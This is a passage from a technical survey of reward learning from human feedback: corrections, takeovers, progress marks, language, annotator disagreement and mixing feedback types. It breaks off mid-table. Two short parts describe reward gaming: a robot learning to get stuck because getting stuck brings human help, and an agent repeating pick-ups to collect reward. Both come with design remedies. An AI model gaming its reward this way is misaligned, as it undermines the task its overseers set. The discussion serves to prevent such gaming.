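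A *correction* starts from something the agent was already doing. Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a full mug over a laptop and someone pushes it to one side. The push lasts a moment and moves the arm at one point, so the learner has to work out what it implies for the rest of the movement. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that bends the whole planned path smoothly around the new point, then treats the push as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. A simpler version compares only two paths:

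$$P(\text{correction}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - r(\xi_{\text{planned}})]\big)$$

The second version is a weaker claim, which is often an advantage. Someone protecting a laptop wants the mug moved quickly and may not care much where it goes. The new path is better than the old one but could be far from the best, and a learner that treats it as a perfect demonstration will copy the person's hurried push.

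People can also correct a robot by moving objects in its surroundings. Most methods assume that the person moves the robot itself, according to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), which adds this option. Sliding a laptop out of the robot's way reveals the same concern as pushing the robot's arm away from the laptop.

The moment when someone steps in is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 participants who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The researchers lined up the path after each correction with the planned one at 30 points and treated the corrected path as better at each one. They assumed that the behaviour before the correction had been getting steadily worse, so they treated each moment as better than the next.

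The preferences from after the correction were better for working out where the person wanted the object to go, while those from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. A combination of the two had the lowest error at working out the goal and wasn't significantly worse than the best at predicting when people would step in. It did about as well for people whose corrections the model had never seen. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to train a robot, so it is still unclear whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

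### Interventions and stops

In an *intervention*, a person takes control while the agent is acting. The recording contains the moment of the takeover and the person's actions afterward. Teams often use those actions as demonstrations, assuming that the person took over because of a bad action by the agent and then did the right thing.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight participants who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. People took over after the robot had been stuck or losing progress for a while. The quality of its latest action barely differed between those moments and the moments when people didn't step in. Their own actions were worse than ordinary demonstrations and often followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. The sample is small, but the result also raises a doubt about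 Wang and Fitzgerald's assumption of steady decline, because a stuck robot isn't necessarily getting worse.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers as hints about what to try. Each step under human control earns a bonus, $b$. An ordinary reinforcement learner would pass that bonus back to earlier steps and come to value whatever had led to the takeover, so a robot could learn to get stuck because getting stuck brings help. To prevent this, the system keeps two estimates of future reward. One, $Q_{\text{task}}$, ignores the bonus. The other guides the policy and trains towards the target

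$$r_{\text{task}} + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $b$ is zero unless a person is in control. The bonus affects the step on which the person acted but can't spread to the steps before it. As the robot improves and people step in less, it also has less influence on training. In simulation and on real robots, this method reached success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

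A *stop* is the simplest intervention. The two options are pressing the button, after which the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing, after which it carries on:

$$P(\text{stop}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\text{stand still}) - r(\text{carry on})]\big)$$

This formula also treats silence as feedback, since a person who doesn't press the button has chosen to let the robot continue. That is risky when the person may not be paying attention. Suppose that standing still is worth 0, carrying on is worth either 2 or −2, and $\beta$ is 1. If the person is watching, an unpressed button multiplies the odds that carrying on is worth 2 by 7.4. If they look away half the time, it should multiply those odds by only 1.7.

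When a few people supervise many robots, they normally can't watch every robot at once. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one operator walks the floor watching twelve robots and calls for takeovers, while another takes control remotely. A robot that nobody interrupts may be doing well, or the operator may be busy with another one. The system uses a trained model to sort the unsupervised recordings into progress, idling, failure and recovery, instead of assuming that an uninterrupted robot is doing well.

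### Marking progress within one recording

Comparisons work best when the two things are alike. Two replies to the same prompt are easy to compare, and so are two attempts at a backflip. Two five-minute Playhouse episodes are much harder to compare because the house layouts, requests and conversations all differ. If one agent built a wobbly tower and another answered two of three questions correctly, it isn't obvious which did better.

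The Playhouse team considered having people repeat the same interaction from the same starting conditions. However, a robotics team often can't restore a room exactly, and long interactions diverge even from an identical start. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows theoretically that comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections can, because a comparison can rank any two trajectories, while demonstrations and corrections only relate trajectories with the same starting state. But the extra information comes from comparisons across different starting states, which the Playhouse team expected people to find hard.

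Its solution was to compare different points within the same episode, using the annotators' marks of progress and regress. When the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, annotators gave positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. They gave negative marks for picking up something else or knocking things over. A sensible clarifying question also counted as positive.

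A positive mark implies that the annotator prefers the situation after it to the situation before it. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the resulting method the *Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry* model, because the two options are now two moments in time. A network estimates the *utility* $U_t$ of everything that has happened up to time $t$. For two moments $t_1 < t_2$ in one episode, the loss depends on the marks between them:

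| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\log \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})$ |
| Only negative | $-\log \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2})$ |
| None | $C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2$ |
| Both kinds | The system ignores the pair |

The first two rows are the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta = 1$. The third keeps the utility flat while nothing notable happens, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly it does so.

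A few clicks can produce many preferences this way. An episode gets 14 marks on average, which divide it into 15 stretches. If all the marks are positive, any two stretches form a preference, giving 105 preferences. If positive and negative marks alternate, only the 14 pairs of neighbouring stretches do. The 105 preferences come from only 14 human judgements, so one misplaced click affects many of them.

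The agent's reward at each step is the change in estimated utility:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U_T - U_0$$

Suppose the utility is 0 at the start, 1 when the agent picks up the duck, 0.2 when it drops it, 1 when it picks it up again and 3 when the duck is on the shelf. The rewards are the changes in utility, +1, −0.8, +0.8 and +2, which add up to 3. They would also add up to 3 without the drop, so the agent gains nothing by dropping the duck and picking it up again. If the system gave a fixed reward for every pick-up, the agent could collect more reward by repeating this. The protection only works if the utility estimate falls after a drop, and discounting weakens it a little because later losses count for less.

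As its developers acknowledge, the method may lead an agent to avoid a necessary step that looks like a setback, such as emptying a box to reach the toy at the bottom. This can happen because annotators find it easiest to judge what has just happened, and the loss treats every mark as equally important.

### How the Playhouse agents did against imitation alone

The Playhouse team compared two agents of the same size. One learned only by imitation. The other started as a trained copy of the first and continued training with both imitation and reinforcement learning on the new reward.

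In live sessions, the second agent had a significantly higher success rate and finished tasks sooner. The team also tested both agents on 162 recorded situations, most of them hard. Each agent continued ten times from the same point, and people judged the results. The second agent again did better, and it also beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters. Reinforcement learning helped at all four network sizes the team tried, with larger gains for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

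The team also tried the more obvious approach of training a network to predict where an annotator would place a positive or negative mark, then using those predictions directly as rewards of +1 and −1. This beat imitation alone but was significantly worse than the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. How a team converts feedback into reward can therefore make a large difference, even when the feedback is the same.

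These experiments didn't test the marks against ordinary comparisons of whole episodes. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so, with robot arms. Annotators identify events such as a dropped cup, and the system learns that progress was lower just after the drop than just before it or after the robot recovered the cup. On four simulated tasks, the researchers trained reward models on the same additional recordings with either these relations or preferences between whole recordings, then used each model to train policies. The success rate, averaged over the course of policy training, was 36.7% with the relations and 19.4% with the preferences. With neither, it was 19.6%, so the preferences didn't help.

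A model trained further on the relations alone ordered events correctly more often than the others, but its predictions varied by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rewards were too small to be useful. This is another form of the Bradley-Terry model's scale problem. Nie and colleagues solved it by also using successful demonstrations, with elapsed time as a rough measure of progress. For each of their real-robot tasks, a person took about a minute to mark the events in five flawed recordings.

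Annotators also seem to find it easier to mark events than to score progress numerically. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 12 annotators label 100 robot recordings in several ways. Scoring progress numerically took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76% of the labels without changes. Marking where each subtask ended and where the robot struggled or lost ground took 1.5 minutes, and reviewers accepted 90%. Acceptance meant only that the labels followed the labeling rules, so accepted labels could still be wrong about progress.

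These marks are then turned into a number. If the robot has completed $k$ of $K$ subtasks and a fraction $p$ of the next one, its progress is $(k + p)/K$. A robot halfway through the seventh of nine steps in building a model aeroplane is at 6.5/9. If it drops the screw it was inserting, it falls back to 6/9 but keeps the credit for the wing it has already attached. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that any error in dividing up the task carries over into the progress labels, so the annotator has to place the boundaries accurately.

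### Descriptions and free language

All the feedback so far concerns particular behaviour. People can also describe what they want in general terms, such as "don't carry liquids over electronics". One such statement can cover thousands of situations that nobody has recorded.

If a statement is about features a computer can already recognise, it is easy to convert into a training signal. Metz and colleagues group similar combinations of state and action, give each group a score and train the reward model on the squared error, as with ratings. A statement that one group is better than another becomes a comparison, trained with the cross-entropy loss. Their descriptions came from a computer that knew the true reward and grouped the data automatically. Real people may not use the same groups, and they often leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them.

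Free language needs an extra step to work out which behaviour fits the words. Jeon and colleagues use the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. Standing still obeys that instruction perfectly, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The choice formula can capture this reasoning. Suppose the person could have said either "don't go into the water" or "stay where you are", and the robot is undecided between two possibilities:

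- The person wants it to go round the water. Going round is worth 2 and standing still is worth 0.
- The person wants it to stay put. Going round is worth 0 and standing still is worth 2.

"Don't go into the water" allows the robot either to go round or to stay put, so on average it is worth 1 whichever the person wants. "Stay where you are" is worth 0 if the person wants the robot to go round and 2 if they want it to stay put. At $\beta = 1$, the first person chooses the water instruction 73% of the time, and the second chooses it 27% of the time. A robot that hears this instruction should therefore be 73% confident that it is meant to go round.

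In a real home, people's feedback isn't limited to a short list of sentences, and the robot has to learn which behaviour fits each sentence. A simpler alternative is to use a classifier to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. However, this reduces "you made the carpet wet" to −1 and discards the useful information about the carpet.

### Faces, gaze and brain activity

People also react to an agent without meaning to teach it. They frown, look at the object it should have picked up, or tense up when it is about to break something. These reactions take no extra effort from someone already watching, so they are attractive when human time is scarce.

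A camera or sensor records signals such as gaze and facial expressions, and a model trained on labelled examples estimates what they mean. To get labels, researchers can film people watching an agent whose score they know and want to be high. The model's estimate then replaces a button press as the feedback, so errors in the estimate become errors in the reward. The signals are also ambiguous. Gaze shows what someone is paying attention to but not whether they approve of it, and a frown may be unrelated to the agent.

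*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews the use of brain activity as feedback, usually measured with electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices an error, the voltage typically dips 80 to 300 milliseconds later and peaks at 200 to 500 milliseconds. This pattern is called an *error-related potential*. Software filters the recording, and a classifier checks it for the pattern. The timing is precise enough to link the reaction to a particular action by the agent, whereas a button press can come a second or more late. But the pattern is faint amid other brain activity. Poole and Lee's example of a clear pattern is an average of 185 trials with one person, while an agent that learns as it goes has to respond to a single trial.

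Errors also become harder to detect reliably as the agent improves. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct actions. If the agent makes a mistake on 10% of its actions, 31% of the actions the classifier flags are errors. If the agent makes mistakes on only 2%, fewer than 8% of the flagged actions are errors, and a learner that penalized every flagged action would mostly penalize correct ones.

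## Which kind of feedback teaches most per hour, and does mixing kinds help?

An agent can learn more from a rating on a ten-point scale than from a comparison, but a rating may take longer to give, and people make mistakes with both. Information theory offers a rough way to combine speed, detail and mistakes in a single measure.

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. If the annotator picks the wrong segment 10% of the time, it carries

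$$1 - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a two-way outcome. A ten-point rating carries at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. Suppose, though, that an annotator who means 6 is equally likely to enter 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. The rating then carries only $\log_2 10 - \log_2 5 = 1$ bit, ignoring the ends of the scale.

The hourly figures depend on how long each answer takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and one robotics team needed 48 seconds per demonstration. The figure of six seconds per rating is a guess. The demonstration in the table has ten steps with five possible actions at each.

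| Feedback | Seconds each | Bits each | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, no mistakes | 4 | 1 | 900 |
| Comparison, 10% wrong | 4 | 0.53 | 478 |
| Rating, no mistakes | 6 | 3.3 | 1,993 |
| Rating, up to two points off | 6 | 1 | 600 |
| Demonstration, no mistakes | 48 | 23.2 | 1,741 |

With mistakes included, ratings come out ahead of comparisons, but they lose that lead if each one takes more than about 7.5 seconds.

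Bits are an imperfect measure of what the agent learns. A demonstration's 23 bits identify one sequence of actions out of nearly ten million, but much of that information may be irrelevant, such as which side of a chair the person walked round. A comparison adds little if the reward model can already predict the answer. If it does so with 95% confidence, the answer adds at most 0.29 bits on average. One bit that corrects a serious error can also improve the agent more than a hundred bits that refine something it already does well.

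### Scores against comparisons

*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested scores against comparisons on four simulated robot tasks. A program with access to the true reward acted as the teacher and scored whole episodes, usually 300 steps long, from 0 to 10. PEBBLE, the method it was tested against, learned from comparisons between 50-step segments. Agents trained on scores did as well as or better than PEBBLE on every task, even though PEBBLE received more than three comparisons for every score they received.

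Despite the apparent large saving, the two methods were roughly equal in viewing time, because a person would have to watch 300 steps to give one score and only 100 to make one comparison. The experiment is better evidence that scores can compete with comparisons than that they save most of the work.

One clear advantage of scores is that any two scored trajectories can form a pair. Three hundred scores yield 44,850 pairs, although these are far from independent. The system converts each pair into a preference and trains the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. Since a small difference in score may be a mistake, it treats trajectories half a point apart as a 92% preference and those five points apart as a 99% preference. This adjustment gave the best results on both tasks tested when random errors were added to the scores, but with larger errors it helped on only one.

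The paper also reports a test with real users, though it gives their number as two in one place and four in another. About 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button. The interface showed users four earlier trajectories with their scores, which helps people stay consistent but gives them more to look at. Nobody in this test gave comparisons, so it can't show whether scores or comparisons are faster for people.

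### Saying what to do, or judging what was done

Suggesting an agent's next action can take a single key press, just like approving its last one. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared the two with 20 students with no machine learning experience. Each student trained one agent on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. At each step, ten students could suggest "left" or "right", and the other ten could agree or disagree with the car's last action. Both groups had about half a second per step and could stop whenever they liked.

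The students who suggested actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps, and their advice was almost twice as accurate when checked against the best policy. Both differences are significant at the usual limit of 0.05. These students also responded to a larger share of their opportunities, but that difference (p = 0.11) is significant only under the researchers' looser limit. Because the sample was small, the researchers counted p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, which is exactly the p-value of one of their results.

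The gap in accuracy greatly affects the information gained per hour. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if suggestions were almost twice as accurate as approvals and disapprovals, the approvals and disapprovals can't have been right much more than half the time. If the mistakes are evenly spread, a two-way answer that is right 55% of the time carries 0.007 bits, so it would take more than 70 such answers to match one comparison with a 10% error rate.

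Bignold and colleagues suspect that the students' reaction time caused much of the gap. The best action in Mountain Car usually stays the same for many steps, so advice to go right is usually still good when it arrives late. An untrained agent changes its action almost at random, so a late "disagree" often applies to a different action from the one the student meant. The gap might therefore be much smaller with an agent that moves slowly or waits for feedback.

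Suggestions also become more informative when there are more actions. With eight actions, a suggestion can carry three bits, while approval still carries at most one. But the person has to know which action is best, and people can often tell that a move was bad without knowing a better one.

### Pointing at what matters

A judgement of "bad" doesn't show the agent what it overlooked, so *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) added a way for annotators to point at the reason. In its system, EXPAND, an annotator watches a recording of the agent, marks actions as good or bad, and puts boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. Software finds the objects and follows them from frame to frame. In the driving game Enduro, the annotator mostly removes the boxes from irrelevant objects.

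The system then makes five copies of each annotated image and blurs everything outside the boxes by different amounts. The agent learns from the judgement on the original and on the copies. A penalty also pushes it to value every action the same in all of them:

$$L_I = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\big|\,Q(s,a) - Q(f_i(s),a)\,\big|$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is the $i$-th blurred copy of the image $s$, and $A$ is the set of available actions. The penalty rises if blurring the scenery changes the value the agent assigns to steering left.

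Three graduate students tested the system on Enduro, with three training runs per method and at most 30 minutes of human time per run. They gave an average of 2,405 judgements without boxes and 2,026 with them. The agents learned significantly better with boxes, despite receiving 16% fewer judgements. These counts are probably of frames rather than key presses, because the system applied each judgement to every frame shown 0.2 to 2 seconds earlier.

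If there are ten objects on the screen, saying which ones matter can provide up to ten bits of information. The amount is much lower in a driving game, because the answer hardly changes from one frame to the next. Even so, learning which objects matter is well worth collecting 16% fewer judgements.

The other EXPAND experiments used a program as the annotator. On a taxi game and Pong, agents reached near-optimal play with 35% less feedback, but on Montezuma's Revenge the boxes made no difference. How the agent used the boxes also mattered, since an agent trained to match its own attention to them failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

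### Six simulated types side by side

Twenty students, three annotators and a few people scoring a robot arm are too few to rank the types of feedback. Larger comparisons use programs instead of people. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions in ten environments: six simulated bodies learning to move, one robot-arm task and three driving situations. For each type, they used 10,000 items per environment, usually segments of up to 50 steps, and trained a separate reward model.

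With error-free feedback, descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as expert agents trained on the true reward, but in others, such as a four-legged walker, every type fell well short of that level.

Descriptions were also the most robust to errors the researchers added, while the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between nearly equal options.

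The simulation probably overstates the value of descriptions. Each description gave the average true reward of a group of similar steps, so the reward model learned the value of something close to a single step, whereas a rating gave it one number for up to 50 steps. A person would have to understand each group well enough to score it, and nobody measured how long that takes.

The same number of items can also take very different amounts of time, depending on the kind of feedback. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take 11 hours, while 10,000 corrections would take 167 hours if each took a minute. With fewer items, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. Part of that drop may come from how the smaller samples were drawn.

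These experiments also show why measuring how much a reward model has learned isn't enough. On the four-legged walker, the learned rewards closely tracked the true ones, but the agents did poorly. On a simulated humanoid, the learned rewards tracked the true ones less closely, yet the agents came close to expert level. An agent needs a reward that leads it to good behaviour, which isn't the same as an accurate score for every segment.

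Metz and colleagues combined the types by putting the six reward models' outputs on a common scale and averaging them. On a running task, the average was as good as the best single type. On a two-legged walker, it was no better than a typical single type and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to models whose predictions seemed more certain didn't reliably improve the results. In a preliminary experiment on the running task, every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type on that task, and adding them to another type lowered its performance.

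### One reward behind several kinds of evidence

Averaging finished reward models has an obvious weakness, because by then each model has already filled the gaps in its own data with guesses. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead train a single reward model on all the feedback at once. They assume that one unknown reward function, $R$, lies behind everything the person does, and that each type of feedback depends on it in its own way. Bayes' rule then combines the types by multiplication:

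$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R)\prod_m p(D_m \mid R)$$

$D_m$ is all the feedback of type $m$, and $p(D_m \mid R)$ is its *likelihood*, the probability of getting that feedback if $R$ were the true reward. The likelihoods for comparisons and demonstrations are versions of the choice formula. For ratings, the system learns where one score ends and the next begins, so the step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. For stops, the person is more likely to intervene the further the agent's recent actions fall short of the best available.

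Nobody can compute this product for every possible reward function, so MAVRL approximates it. A neural network, $q$, gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\Big[\sum_m \log p(D_m \mid R)\Big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)$$

The system samples possible rewards from the network and adjusts the network so that they better explain each type of feedback. The second term in the training objective keeps the network close to its starting assumptions where there is little evidence. Demonstrations and stops also depend on long-term consequences, so a second network estimates future reward. Another term keeps the two networks consistent.

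Different types of feedback can fill each other's gaps. In small grid worlds, demonstrations made the model confident about rewards along the demonstrated route but left it uncertain elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the model to overrate places that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings located the goal but revealed little about its surroundings, while stops marked the dangerous areas. Combining all four produced a learned reward close to the true one.

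Baur and colleagues scored the resulting agents on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. On a grid with a cliff, the best single type of feedback gave a score of 84, all four types together gave 100, and averaging separately trained models gave 55. But on a simulated lunar lander, demonstrations alone gave 116 and the full mixture gave 94.

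In most of these results, the model trained on the mixture had more data than the single-type models. On the grids it received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, while each single-type model received only the feedback of its own type. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which every model received the same total number of items, 256 for the lunar lander and 64 for the other tasks.

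| Feedback, same number of items | Cliff grid | Sparse-reward grid | Trap grid | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 59 | 70 | 75 | 48 |
| Demonstrations only | 45 | 61 | 45 | 116 |
| Ratings only | 62 | 65 | 59 | 57 |
| Demonstrations and ratings | 99 | 88 | 56 | 101 |
| All four types | 62 | 53 | 46 | 112 |

On two further tasks, almost everything scored above 97. Many of the differences on the grids could be due to chance, but the case for mixing is clearly much weaker here. One well-chosen pair did very well on two grids, but using all four types was worse than using comparisons alone on the trap grid. A real team would also find it harder to choose the pair or divide the budget. For each case, the researchers tried at least 125 combinations of budget split and training settings and kept the best one by true reward, which a team learning from people doesn't have.

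The budget also counts a demonstration and a rating as one item each, although they can take very different amounts of time. None of the feedback in these or the six-type experiments came from people.

### When one type gets too much trust

MAVRL spares the team from choosing how much weight to give each type, but the rationality coefficients, β, still do much of that work. A small example shows how. Suppose a person wants a robot to carry a mug around a laptop rather than over it. The learner is considering two possible rewards. Under the right one, going around is worth 1 more than going over, and under the wrong one it is worth 1 less. Each answer then multiplies the odds of the reward it supports by

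$$\frac{\sigma(\beta)}{\sigma(-\beta)} = e^{\beta}$$

so β is the weight of one answer on a logarithmic scale. The person answers three comparisons with a β of 2 and gets one wrong, which leaves a net weight of +2 for the right reward. They then give one demonstration with an awkward joystick, and the mug goes over the laptop. Their true β for demonstrations is 0.5, which means that this happens 38% of the time.

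| β the learner assumes for the demonstration | Total weight for the right reward | Confidence in the right reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | +2 | 88% |
| 0.5 (correct) | +1.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −3 | 5% |

If the robot assumes β is 5, one slip of the joystick outweighs the three comparisons, and the robot assigns 95% probability to the wrong reward. Underestimating β does less harm. If the person's β is 5 and they demonstrate correctly, but the robot assumes 0.5, it assigns 92% probability to the right reward instead of 99.9%.

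Baur and colleagues found the same danger on a larger scale when they generated almost random comparisons or demonstrations that the learner still treated as reliable.

| Feedback | Cliff grid | Sparse-reward grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types, β correct | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| All four, β too high for comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| All four, β too high for demonstrations | 38 | 50 | 73 |
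| Comparisons only, β too high | 47 | 20 | 43 |
| Demonstrations only, β too high | 15 | 10 | 43 |

Mixing protected well against bad comparisons and also helped against bad ratings and stops, but it didn't protect against bad demonstrations. Each grid had only one demonstration, yet when it was bad, the 384 other pieces of feedback couldn't repair the damage. This is probably because the formula treats every step of a demonstration as a separate choice, so one bad recording counts as a long series of confident answers.

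### Estimating β for each type

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the learner assumes. If they choose an option worth 1 less than the best, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\beta}$. That is 37% at a β of 1 and 0.7% at a β of 5, so a learner that assumes the higher value will almost rule out the true reward.

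They also found that the best type to ask for depends on β. In simulation, demonstrations were the most informative type when people were highly reliable, but comparisons were better when people were unreliable, even with the same β for both types. An unreliable demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, many of which reveal nothing about the reward. With a comparison, the system can choose two options that differ in an aspect of the reward that is still uncertain. This is evidence against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

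To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues tell people what reward to aim for, collect their feedback, and find the value that makes it most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid r_{\text{known}}, \beta)$$

Here $c_i$ is the person's $i$-th choice. In simulation, a fitted β worked much better than the usual default of 1 when feedback was poor. It also helped with some systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't describe, such as undervaluing later rewards. It didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about what would happen, because no single β described their behaviour well.

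Seven people then tried the method on a grid-navigation task, where slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the system learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose between the two types. This is direct human evidence that mixing works better with a separate β for each type, but the study was small and used one simple task.

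Calibration also takes time. For each reward, the system used 20 pieces of feedback of a given type to fit β and only five to learn the reward itself. That is reasonable if the same β applies to many later tasks, but tiredness or new controls could change β.

Twenty answers don't determine β very precisely, either. Suppose the options in each calibration comparison differ by 1 in reward and the person gets 15 of 20 right. The best estimate of β is $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.1. But the person's long-run accuracy could easily be between 65% and 85%, so β could be between 0.6 and 1.7. Since Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when the estimate is poor, a cautious team would use a value closer to 0.6.

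## What should be done when people disagree or answer badly?

The rationality coefficient treats unexpected answers as random errors. But two annotators can give opposite answers without either making a mistake. How a team should handle the answers depends on why they differ.

### Four reasons for opposite answers

Suppose someone asks an agent to put a cup near them. Two annotators watch the recording, and one marks it as a success while the other marks it as a failure. There are four likely explanations:

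- One of them slipped, for example by pressing the wrong button.
- They read the question differently. To one, "near" means within reach, and to the other it means in the same room.
- They know different things. Only one knows that the person can't bend down to pick up a cup from the floor.
- They have different values. One wants the agent to obey at once, and the other thinks it should have finished helping someone else first.

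Averaging works well when annotators disagree because of careless mistakes, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If annotators disagree because they read the question differently, the remedy is to make the question clearer. If they disagree because only some of them know a relevant fact, the remedy is to tell everyone that fact or give more weight to those who know it.

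When people disagree because their values differ, there is no error for extra labels to average out. If 60% of people want A and 40% want B, a majority of three randomly chosen people picks A 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. The extra labels make the team surer that A is the more popular choice, but 40% of people still want B. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and recording disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences.

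In practice, the causes are hard to tell apart. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot replies. Preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these diverging pairs and listed the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Reply length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Ambiguous prompts played a part in about a fifth, and errors in the replies, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively.

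One study concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. It probably underestimates mistakes, because its list of ten causes omits them and someone looking for a reason why two people disagreed can nearly always find one.

A better test is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, this is the expected rate if each answer matched the person's real preference 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time, so a team should look for different values only when people disagree more than 32% of the time.

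Some answers may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people will choose between two replies even if they had no view beforehand, and that researchers have no good way to detect when this happens.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label at random will still agree on some items. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

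$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each label half the episodes "success". By chance, both would say "success" on 25% of episodes and "failure" on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$.

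The same 80% agreement gives a very different kappa when one label is more common:

| Share of episodes each annotator labels "success" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

Each annotator labels 90% of the episodes as successes and 10% as failures, but they never mark the same episode as a failure. The negative kappa reflects this disagreement, which makes the labels useless for finding failures.

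But kappa can also fall as an agent improves, even if the annotators are just as careful. Suppose two annotators each judge 90% of episodes correctly. They will agree on 82% of episodes, however good the agent is. Kappa will be 0.64 when the agent succeeds half the time, and 0.25 when it succeeds 95% of the time. A team that compares kappas from early and late in training could therefore wrongly conclude that its annotators have become less careful.

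For ordered scales, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both low. Kappa can't show whether people disagree because they made mistakes or because their values differ.

### Repeated labels and majority vote

Teams usually correct for accidental mistakes by collecting several labels for each item and keeping the most common one. Collecting three labels per item triples the human time, so the same budget covers a third as many items.

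In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what majority voting discards. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on five qualities, including toxicity, and collected 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply gave different scores in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using five different methods to handle the disagreement.

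| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
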